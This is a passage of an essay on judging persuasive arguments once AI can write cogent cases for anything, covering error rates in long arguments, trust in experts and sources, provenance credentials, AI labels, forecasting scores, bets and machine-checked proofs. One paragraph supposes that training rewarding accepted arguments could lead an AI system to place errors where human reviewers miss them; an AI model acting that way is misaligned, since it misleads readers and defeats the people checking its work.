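| Shopkeeper | 95% | 51% | 50% |

All three can truthfully say that they read the report and found nothing wrong with it. Finding nothing wrong has a likelihood ratio of 100 for the engineer and 1.05 for the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper would be wrong to conclude that the report must be right because it seems to have no errors. To avoid this mistake, readers can ask whether a wrong step would have looked any different to them. For the steps on metal fatigue, the shopkeeper would have to say no. Experiments on how well listeners spot inaccurate claims suggest that the mistake is common.

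The opposite mistake is to dismiss the report because the company paid for it. An engineer who did that after checking all twenty steps would be discarding strong evidence. The shopkeeper would be discarding much less, but would still be wrong to conclude that the bridge is unsafe. The company would have ordered the same report whether or not the bridge was safe, so the payment isn't evidence either way. It does give the engineer a reason to look for things the report omits, such as an unfavourable inspection.

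### How small errors add up

Even a careful reader has trouble with a long argument. Suppose a reader judges each step correctly 98% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of judging every step correctly is 0.98 raised to the number of steps, which is about 67% for 20 steps and 36% for 50. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this worry to David Hume and apply it to mathematics. With one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

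The 67% figure covers two kinds of mistake, rejecting a sound step and accepting a bad one. A reader this accurate will wrongly object to something in a sound 20-step argument about a third of the time. Accepting an argument with one bad step is much rarer, because the reader would have to misjudge that step, which has a 2% chance of happening. A sound argument is therefore 49 times as likely to pass as one with a single bad step, and a reader who finds no fault can go from 50% to 98% confidence that the argument is sound.

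That result depends on the reader being equally good at every step. A reader who is always right about nineteen steps and right 60% of the time about the twentieth also averages 98%. If an arguer puts the flaw in that twentieth step, the reader will miss it 40% of the time. Finding no fault then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the reader's confidence in the argument from 50% to 60%. In a 50-step argument, a reader could average 98% and still get one step wrong every time, and a dishonest arguer could put the flaw there. An AI system wouldn't have to plan this, since training that rewards arguments people accept will tend to favour errors in places where people miss them.

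Readers may also be looking in the wrong places. A human expert's mistakes are usually in the hard parts of a proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that incorrect proofs by language models often failed at steps with trivial logical errors. In one case, when the researchers later showed GPT-5.2 a faulty step from its own proof, it called the step invalid and rated the problem 1 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 5. Someone used to human proofs might well skim that line. (Software that checks formal proofs would catch it, but few arguments outside mathematics come in a form such software can read.)

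A long argument is safer when more than one line of reasoning supports its conclusion. In a chain of twenty steps, an error rate of 2% per step gives a 33% chance of at least one error. If the same twenty steps form two independent lines of ten, and either line is enough to establish the conclusion, both fail only about 3% of the time. Viteri and DeDeo found dense cross-links of this sort in 48 computer-assisted proofs and in four works by people. They modelled a reader who errs on 1% of steps and who lets confidence in a conclusion count in favour of the steps leading to it. The reader's average confidence in the final theorem was 91% for Spinoza's *Ethics*, 94% for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and above 99.9% for Euclid's geometry. Few philosophers would be 91% confident in Spinoza's system. The model describes how people become sure of things, and as Viteri and DeDeo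 acknowledge, false beliefs can support each other in the same way.

More arguments for a conclusion do not always make it more likely to be true. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) shows that each further path to a mathematical conclusion raises its probability if mathematicians who accept the conclusion would be more likely to accept the claims along that path than those who reject it. Extra arguments from a chatbot that could argue either side may not meet this condition.

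### What an unchecked argument can teach

The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Daniel Garber both tried to describe what happens when someone learns a fact of logic. In Good's account, discovering that a theory implies a piece of evidence raises the probability of that evidence, given the theory, from below 1 to exactly 1, even without a new observation.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, showed that this kind of account fails in a famous case. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way they couldn't explain. In 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of gravity predicted the shift, which made him more confident in the theory. But since the shift was already certain, its probability given the theory was 1, so under Good's rule Einstein's confidence should not have changed.

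Garber's own proposal avoids this problem by allowing people to be unsure whether a theory entails the evidence. He thinks not knowing the first prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has. In his example, someone gives the theory a probability of 0.4, the entailment 0.4, and both together 0.3. If they learn that the entailment holds, they should raise the theory's probability to 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75.

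Someone who hears an argument for the entailment but can't check it learns only that somebody produced a convincing argument. Garber's example is easy to combine with the earlier likelihood ratios of 3 and 1.06 if the argument bears on the theory only through the entailment.

| What the person learns | Confidence in the entailment | Confidence in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 40% |
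| There is a strong argument for the entailment, and such arguments are cheap | 41% | 41% |
| There is a strong argument for the entailment, and such arguments are costly | 67% | 56% |
| The entailment holds, because the person has checked it | 100% | 75% |

An unchecked argument therefore works like testimony, and it is poor testimony when arguments are easy to produce. Even then, an argument the reader has checked is worth the full 75%.

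Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, rejects Garber's account and finds it bizarre that a truth of pure logic could confirm a theory about planets. In his view, Mercury's orbit confirmed Einstein's theory, and discovering the entailment only made Einstein more confident, as a drug might have. The comparison seems too harsh, because the discovery, unlike a drug, gave Einstein a good reason to be more confident. But the table doesn't depend on who is right. Even if only the orbit confirmed the theory, Einstein still had to work out the entailment before he could use the orbit as evidence, and so does anyone else who hears the argument.

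### Where the content view holds

Jerusalem Demsas, writing in The Argument, expects an argument's content to matter more as AI spreads. Responding to Joe Weisenthal's cynicism, she argues that a chatbot can make a cogent case for anything only when nobody is arguing the other side. In a public debate, the case has to hold up against the best counterargument, in front of a silent audience that can compare the two. She thinks that once AI has made everyone's prose sound cogent, undecided readers will have to decide based on the arguments.

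Some readers of The Argument were not convinced. One had found that polished AI texts on opposite sides don't address each other's points, which makes it hard to see where they disagree. Another said that people with other jobs have to decide what is worth reading before they read it, and that this has become much harder. Demsas replied that she was far more optimistic about AI's analytical rigour. She may be right, but it doesn't follow that readers will judge content better once they can no longer use style as a guide.

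The content view works best for short arguments, where there are few places to hide a mistake. The premises also need to be public, so that a reader can look them up and see what else is on record. The reader has to be competent enough to recognize a false step and have time to check every step. A claim that a council's budget doesn't add up can meet all these conditions if the accounts are online. The case for or against a national health insurance law meets hardly any of them for most voters.

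People can sometimes judge a chatbot's argument better by asking for its three main premises and the source of each, instead of another two thousand words. But an argument about metal fatigue can only be simplified so far for a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper would do better to ask an engineer, and would then be relying on the engineer's competence and honesty rather than on the argument.

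## The view that trust should move to sources and provenance

A shopkeeper who decides to ask an engineer about the bridge still has to choose an engineer. Defenders of trust in sources think most people can do that better than they can judge an argument about metal fatigue. The shopkeeper can find out who the engineer works for and whether the bridges that engineer passed as safe are still standing. A chatbot can't create a twenty-year record of safe bridges, although it can write a new argument in seconds.

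### Believing that someone else has good reasons

The classic defence of relying on experts is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and countless other things, without having the evidence himself. He could imagine collecting it for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if they don't understand the expert's reasons. Hardwig had done badly at first-year calculus and suspected he could never follow the case for relativity, yet he thought it rational to believe in it. If such beliefs were irrational, he pointed out, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

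Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. In his view, a layperson can raise an objection with an expert but has to let the expert judge it, even if the objection still seems good to the layperson afterwards. Scott Alexander deferred in much the same way when he found a theory about the Bronze Age convincing but continued to believe the archaeologists.

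Hardwig thinks laypeople can reject an expert's opinion on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the matter, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such ad hominem attacks matter much more when they come from laypeople than from other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and so have less need to know about the bias.

He also insists that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A reader might trust a newspaper, which trusted a think tank, which relied on a chatbot's report that nobody had checked. Each step looks reasonable, but nobody in the chain knows whether the report is right.

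Hardwig's account is less helpful when experts disagree. He thinks laypeople who can't rank the experts must suspend judgment or pick a side on grounds that aren't rational.

### What a novice can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful about a novice's ability to choose between rival experts. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Easily produced AI arguments weaken some of these kinds of evidence much more than others.

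Arguments lose the most value as evidence. A novice who can't check experts' arguments can still infer from how they argue which of them knows more. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably has the better grasp of the subject. Goldman thought quick, smooth replies were a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can also produce them. A chatbot nearly always has an immediate reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, traced the AI's advantage over champion debaters and other experts to how fast it brought up large amounts of information. That speed may well show that a system knows a lot, but the same system would presumably be as quick when arguing the other side.

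*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) calls features of AI text such as fluency "honest non-signals". A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, but a language model is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. People have learned to discount advertising because they know that boasting is easy. AI prose is also easy to produce, but it looks as if it took effort.

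Maynard makes a similar point about interests. A chatbot earns no commission and has no election to win, so readers lack one of their usual reasons for suspicion. But whoever asked for the text may have had a strong interest in it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company funding. Companies may also have backed more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Information about funding is as useful as ever, but AI makes it easier to hide, because an essay a lobbyist ordered from a chatbot can look like the work of a neutral machine.

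Credentials keep more of their value as evidence, because an impostor can't get a medical licence by writing persuasively. But they will lose value where institutions award them for written work that a model could have done, just as cover letters lost value on Freelancer.com.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can score experts without being experts themselves, because many claims that only experts can judge today will be easy for anyone to judge later. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can only guess now whether it will happen, but people there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who has no idea which repair a car needs can tell whether it starts afterwards. AI's ability to argue for any conclusion doesn't weaken this evidence, because an argument can't change whether the car starts.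 Experts with good records can also vouch for others, which extends trust beyond the few people whose predictions someone has checked. But a juror can't look up a witness's record, and for many sources nobody has kept one.

### Three endorsements or one

A source's endorsement is evidence for a claim if the source endorses true claims more often than false ones. Suppose a magazine endorses 80% of the true claims it investigates and 30% of the false ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7, so it should raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 73%. An arguer who endorses everything has a ratio of 1, so their endorsement shouldn't change the reader's confidence. The magazine is informative mainly because it rejects most false claims. If it endorsed every true claim, its ratio would rise only to 3.3, but if it endorsed only 10% of false claims,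 the ratio would rise to 8.

If three magazines like this each check a claim independently, their endorsements have a combined ratio of about 19. But if all three receive the same AI-written brief, and one checks it with its usual care while the other two copy the verdict, their endorsements together are worth only one.

Goldman proves this for two sources, X and Y, and a claim H:

P(X and Y endorse | H) / P(X and Y endorse | not H) = [P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

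If Y always copies X, the last fraction is 1 divided by 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if it copies X 40% of the time whether the claim is true or false. Y adds something only if it can catch X's mistakes. For example, if Y agrees with X on 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the last fraction is 1.5.

| What the reader sees | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
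| One arguer who endorses everything | 1 | 50% |
| Three magazines that printed a made-to-order AI brief without checking it | 1 | 50% |
| One magazine that checked | 2.7 | 73% |
| Three magazines, two of which copied the one that checked | 2.7 | 73% |
| Two magazines, the second with some ability to catch the first's mistakes | 4 | 80% |
| Three magazines that checked independently | 19 | 95% |

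The same three articles could have a combined ratio of 1, 2.7 or 19, depending on how they came about, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the articles alone.

### How provenance tools work

Content Credentials are the best-known attempt to attach a history to a file. A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC maintains the technical standard, C2PA. A camera that supports the standard runs a new photograph through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if a single pixel changed. The camera writes this string into a manifest, along with statements about details such as the time and the device, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to its holder. A viewer's software can then recompute the string, compare it with the one in the manifest, and check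 the signature and the certificate. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.

Leica, Sony and Nikon sell cameras that can do this, Google's Pixel 10 phones sign the photos their camera app takes, and OpenAI adds credentials to the images its models generate. But many websites strip out the manifest when people upload a file, and a paragraph pasted into a message usually loses the record of its history. This is a serious gap when it comes to arguments, which are mostly text. Signing can also go wrong. In 2025 Nikon suspended its service and revoked certificates after a photographer got a camera to sign an image it had not taken.

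A valid credential shows that the holder of a key signed certain statements and that nobody has altered the file since, but the statements may still be false. A lobbyist, for example, can validly sign a misleading report. A missing credential shows very little as long as most honest files don't have one. Still, knowing a file's origin helps a reader who also knows the source's record, and credentials make it harder for a forger to impersonate a newspaper.

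Other tools would show that an account belongs to a person. In 2024 Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer, perhaps a government office, would check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then put one on the person's phone. The phone could prove mathematically to a website that it held a valid credential without revealing whose. The site would also receive a code that was the same each time that person came back but different on every other site. The site could then allow one account per person without learning anyone's name.

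With such a system, an official running a public consultation could know that 5,000 comments came from 5,000 people, but still couldn't treat them as independent judgments. Everyone might have pasted in text from the same chatbot, and some might have rented out their credentials.

### Whether people discount AI as a source

Labels are a simpler measure. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy AI-generated content to label it, and that two similar American bills from 2023 did not pass. For text on matters of public interest, the Act doesn't require a label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption is close to what a defender of trust in sources would want, because it gives readers someone to hold to account.

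Labelling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Average support was 9.74 points higher after reading than before, though this isn't strictly a persuasive effect because the experiment had no group that read nothing. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger, so any reduction from the AI label was probably less than a third of the average rise. The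 difference was this small even though almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

If sources matter as much as Goldman thinks, these readers made a mistake. A policy expert risks their reputation by recommending a policy, while GPT-4o would probably have argued against the same policy if asked. Defenders of content can reply that identical messages deserve identical treatment, especially since the researchers had corrected the factual errors. That is fair for claims the readers could check themselves, but the researchers had deliberately chosen policies that few people know much about.

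The debate study mentioned earlier, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, reports contrary evidence. The researchers turned transcripts of debates involving GPT-4-era models into audio, gave both speakers similar voices, and played the recordings to 15 people. Five listeners who didn't know AI was involved reported changing their position 62.0% of the time. The figure was 34.1% for five who knew that at least one speaker was an AI, and 34.9% for five who knew which speakers were AIs. With only five people in each group, one or two open-minded listeners could account for much of this apparently large effect.

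*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which telling people they were talking to an AI made them easier to persuade. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move everyone away from their initial view. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change a machine's, so they argue back less. They then also miss the chance to remind themselves why they held their view.

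These results partly fit together. When Tomaino replaced the conversation with a one-way message, which gave readers no one to argue with, the AI lost its advantage. This agrees with the small difference that Gallegos and colleagues found. The debate listeners are harder to explain, since they couldn't argue back either. However, they did hear an opposing speaker, and may have given that speaker more credit once they knew about the AI. A conspiracy theory experiment covered by PsyPost is also hard to explain. Conversations with an AI reduced belief whether or not people recognised it as AI, but Tomaino's account would predict a bigger change among those who did. One guess is that people defend a conspiracy theory they care about whoever they are talking to.

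A label therefore can't be relied on to make people more careful, and in conversation it might make them less careful. Encouraging people to argue back looks more promising. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it.

### Outsiders, insiders and buyers

Trusting sources puts people without a track record at a disadvantage. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, mailed pages of formulas to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Two other mathematicians there had reportedly turned him down. Hardy could prove some of the formulas, and later wrote that others had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. His reasoning relied on good fakes being hard to make, and language models have made that much less safe to assume. A mathematician who receives 200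 plausible AI-written proofs a year may well stop reading work from unknown people.

Ramanujan succeeded because one competent mathematician read his work and then vouched for him. Trust in sources always depends on somebody judging content in this way, because reputations would have no basis if everyone considered only who was speaking.

Established sources can also share a bias. Goldman points out that a field may leave out certain viewpoints and so miss evidence, or exaggerate its findings to attract funding. Agreement among its members is then weaker evidence than it seems, and outsiders have trouble noticing the bias. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses a worse case, in which Claire grew up among racists and came to believe that white people are superior. If she lives in an echo chamber, where people have learned to distrust all outside sources, relying on the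 sources she trusts will keep her there. Goldman could say that her sources copy each other and should count as one, but she would probably have to learn that from somebody she distrusts.

A source can also sell its endorsement. Suppose the magazine does this for one claim in ten, whether or not the claim is true. It now endorses 82% of true claims and 37% of false ones, so the ratio between the two rates falls only from 2.7 to 2.2. Even a reader who has carefully tracked the magazine's record will raise their confidence in a paid-for claim from 50% to 69%, although the endorsement is no evidence that the claim is true. A source that rarely sells its endorsement can therefore keep most of its influence, which gives buyers a reason to pay for it.

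### When the source is an AI

Language models can have track records too. If a model answers some kind of medical question correctly more often than most doctors, Hardwig's case for deferring to experts seems to apply to it. Goldman's novice can judge the model's record without settling the objection that a model doesn't have reasons in the way a doctor does.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities. According to preemptionism, an authority's answer should replace the user's own reasons. The paper rejects this for AI, partly because the systems are opaque and give few signs when they are failing, and argues that the answer should be one reason among others. Suppose a doctor starts out 50% confident that a patient has a disease. A diagnostic system reports the disease, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but the doctor knows something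 about the patient that the system wasn't told, with a ratio of one third. Deferring to the system would raise the doctor's confidence to 90%, while counting both pieces of evidence would raise it to 75%, which is clearly the better estimate. But if the doctor's doubt comes from the same scan that the system analysed, the system's answer may already reflect it, and the doctor could be counting it twice.

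*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that, to be trustworthy, such systems should show that they are competent and give answers that others can test, with provenance systems to support this. Outside evaluators could do some of the testing. But even a trustworthy model creates a problem if everyone uses it. If three newspapers ask the same chatbot to check a claim, their three checks may provide hardly more evidence than one.

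A model's record also covers only the kinds of request people have tested. A model that is usually right when asked whether a claim is true will still write a case for a false claim when asked for one. It is a selective source when it answers questions, but close to an arguer who endorses everything when it is told what to argue. Readers can't tell from the model's name which kind of request produced a text, so they would often learn more from seeing the prompt.

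## The view that predictions, bets and proofs should replace persuasion

A reader who doesn't know a text's source or the prompt behind it can still ask for something to check, such as the result of a bet. Around 1651, some physicians who used chemical remedies, and were kept out of teaching by the medical establishment, offered their rivals a wager, with each side depositing 300 florins. They proposed to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and pleurisy from hospitals and army camps, divide them by lot, let each side treat half, and then count the funerals on each side.

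In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) presents this wager as a model. He complains that universities reward academics mainly for telling a good story, which favours eloquent people who leave out the evidence against their claims. Now that chatbots can write eloquently, someone who shares this view would ask for a dated forecast, a bet, a repeated experiment or a proof, and pay little attention to the accompanying essay.

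A test keeps its value because good prose can't change the result. Suppose a drug trial comes out favourable 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises a reader's confidence that the drug works from 50% to 94%. A chatbot can write a better press release for a useless drug, but it can't raise the drug's 5% chance of a favourable result.

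People can still cheat with forecasts by hiding the wrong ones, just as an advocate can quote only favourable studies, and language models make this problem worse. Suppose someone uses a model to run 1,024 accounts that comment on the stock market. Each week half the remaining accounts predict a rise and half a fall, and the owner deletes the ones that were wrong. After ten weeks, one account is left, and all ten of its predictions were correct. A forecasting record is therefore worth little unless readers know that it includes everything its owner predicted.

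### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasts worth making are uncertain, so a good score has to reward people for stating the right degree of confidence. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) compares forecasters with someone who says 50% every time and so always scores 0.25.

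Suppose a forecaster's real confidence is q and the stated probability is p. The forecaster should expect a score of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster's answer doesn't affect q(1 − q). The other term is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by being honest. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score if the real confidence is 70% |
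|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Squaring matters here. If the score were just the gap, this forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics. He recruited 284 experts, who made 82,361 predictions in total, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, those forecasts would get an average Brier score of 0.25, the same as if the experts had said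 50% each time.

Tetlock found that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, according to a passage from his book that Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*. Tetlock attributes much of this to how the media choose guests. A producer will prefer a guest with an exciting story about a coming coup in Saudi Arabia to one who thinks little will probably change, but the second is usually the better forecaster. So among television pundits, a confident and gripping story was, if anything, a slightly bad sign, though not a reason to believe the opposite. Tetlock also thinks experts are very good at asking questions and imagining possible futures, which is a good reason to listen to them but not to adopt their level of confidence.

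### Bets and markets

Before the 2012 American presidential election, Nate Silver's model put the odds of Barack Obama winning at between 3 and 4 to 1, and Silver offered a critic a bet. The public editor of the New York Times, which hosted his blog, disapproved. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that a bet need not give Silver a stake in Obama's victory, because Silver should be willing to take either side at his model's odds and could toss a coin to choose. Tabarrok wanted the newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which one only after the election.

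A pundit who claims to be 90% sure of something should be willing to risk $90 to win $10. A pundit who really is 90% sure expects to break even on that bet. A bluffer who thinks the chance is 50% expects to lose $40, and that loss is the "tax". But the bluffer pays no more than anyone else to have a chatbot write an essay.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, goes much further. In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), he calls people who won't bet on their beliefs knaves. A reader replied that such people may just dislike risk, which seems right. Tyler Cowen worried that a duty to bet would act as a tax on ideas, and suggested that scholars disclose their investments instead, since those are their real bets. Caplan answered that an index fund is a bet on many things at once. He added in *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* that someone who expects unemployment to fall to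 4% has no special reason to buy shares if investors already expect the same.

Hanson proposed letting anyone bet on a disputed scientific claim and treating the market odds as the expert consensus. In such a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if the claim turns out true, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Hanson imagined Alfred Wegener offering bets on continental drift at those odds. Geologists who called his theory impossible would have had to put up money to lower the price, or leave it alone and so concede that the theory had a real chance. An advocate would also have to persuade bettors, who lose money if they fall for a bad argument, rather than the average listener.

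Inspired by Hanson's paper, economists in Stockholm later set up a small-scale market for betting on which psychology studies would fail when other researchers repeated them, as Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) reports. Even a trader who found every paper convincing would still have to judge whether each result would appear again.

### How long a record takes

One correct forecast or one won bet says little about its maker, and even a long record separates good sources from mediocre ones slowly. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a source is right 70% of the time or only 60%, on independent yes-or-no questions. The reader accepts a 5% chance of mistaking the weaker source for the better one, and wants an 80% chance of recognising the better one. The usual approximation for the number of questions is:

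n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The reader would trust the source if it got at least 95 of the 142 questions right.

| Accuracy the reader hopes for | Accuracy to rule out | Questions needed | Years, at ten questions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | about 13 | about 1 |
| 70% | 50% | about 37 | about 4 |
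| 70% | 60% | about 142 | about 14 |
| 65% | 60% | about 583 | about 58 |

Few commentators have a record as long as that of the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the coming year and is unusually conscientious about scoring them. It has graded 69 predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits, its success rate is 48%. If the predictions were independent and equally hard, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 60%, because there are so few of them. The report also chooses its own questions and grades its own answers, though it publishes its reasons so that readers can dispute a grade.

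AI may shorten the wait by scoring predictions people made long ago. A columnist with thirty years of articles may already have made the 142 predictions. The Economist used AI to check its own predictions, according to Feedbagel's *The Economist uses AI to audit the accuracy of its own predictions*. Grunberg's *Prediction* quotes the magazine's finding that its record was good when it departed moderately from the consensus and worse when it was outlandish. The magazine had recently said that oil traders were in "la-la land" for expecting a price of $88 by the end of the year, and oil then fell to just over $70. Most old predictions are vaguer than that, so their scores depend heavily on how the grader reads them.

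### When the arguer is also a good forecaster

Until recently, language models were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better) on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting systems. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had 0.081. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

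Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of ten professionals and the ten best bots on the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer, which is far too small to tell from chance. The professionals still did better as individuals, taking six of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest.

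Some people dispute that AI has caught up. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. It also takes some questions from prediction markets, and *The copier line* calculates that none of its 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market price they had seen. A system could therefore do well on those questions by staying close to the price. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. But the Metaculus contests, which used current human forecasts, also came out nearly level, so the best AI systems are probably about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months.

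Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe a scenario in which the answer is no and one in which it is yes, and then to give a probability. The scenarios resemble the two essays on the health insurance law, but Metaculus scores only the probability. However convincing the scenarios are, they matter only insofar as they help the bot reach a better number.

Readers can use a chatbot in the same way. Suppose a system with a good record gives a 20% chance that insurance premiums will rise by a tenth next year. A reader then asks it for the best case that they will, and it writes a superb one. If the essay contains only what the system had already considered, the reader should stay near 20%, however convincing the essay is. The reader should change that estimate only after learning something the forecast left out. A forecast can miss such information because, as De Neufville notes, AI forecasters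 can't always open web pages that people can read.

It therefore helps to see the reasons for a forecast next to the number. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and reasons from three AI forecasting companies, alongside forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community, and tracks the outcomes. Readers can check the reasons for factual mistakes without judging how persuasive they are.

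### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can accept a computer-checked proof without relying on its author's track record. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. A bad step fails the check however plausible it looks, so the proof can come from an unreliable system. Barring a bug in the kernel, a statement that doesn't follow from the rules has practically no chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio is enormous.

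Proofs that a computer can check help outsiders like Ramanujan. A mathematician who receives 200 AI-written proofs a year from strangers could ask for versions in Lean, have a computer check them overnight, and read only the theorem statements of those that pass.

Somebody still has to read the statements, because Lean checks what the author wrote, which may not be what the author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 is 0. If someone uses them to define a council's balance as its income minus its spending, Lean will accept a proof that the balance is never below zero. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the council is in debt. Such a mistake is much easier to find than an error in a thousand-line proof, though a statement can depend on a long series of definitions, any of which could contain one.

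A checker tests only whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so it could pass the haulage company's report on the bridge even if the report used the wrong strength for the steel.

### What people choose to be tested on

Forecasters can look good by choosing easy questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Scott Alexander's blog, points out that being right every time about whether the sun will rise is no achievement. A fair comparison is therefore between forecasters who answered the same questions. Metaculus also ranks bots by total score rather than average, which rewards answering more questions.

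Bets are harder to compare. Caplan had won 14 out of 14 when he wrote *What a Bet Shows*, and he argues that such a record is strong evidence, though a single bet isn't. Fourteen coin tosses all come up heads one time in 16,384. But someone who accepts only bets with a 90% chance of winning will win all 14 about 23% of the time. Each opponent thought the bet was worth taking, so Caplan evidently knew better than the people who bet against him, but they may not have been good forecasters.

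A small bet does little to deter a rich arguer from making a false claim. A lobbyist whose client would gain $10 million from a vote can lose $1,000 on a bet and treat it as an advertising expense. In a market, the lobbyist would have to keep spending to hold the price too high, because others could profit by betting against it. Tabarrok's bet, which puts part of a salary at stake, would hurt more to lose, but it requires an employer who wants accurate forecasts, and the lobbyist's employer doesn't.

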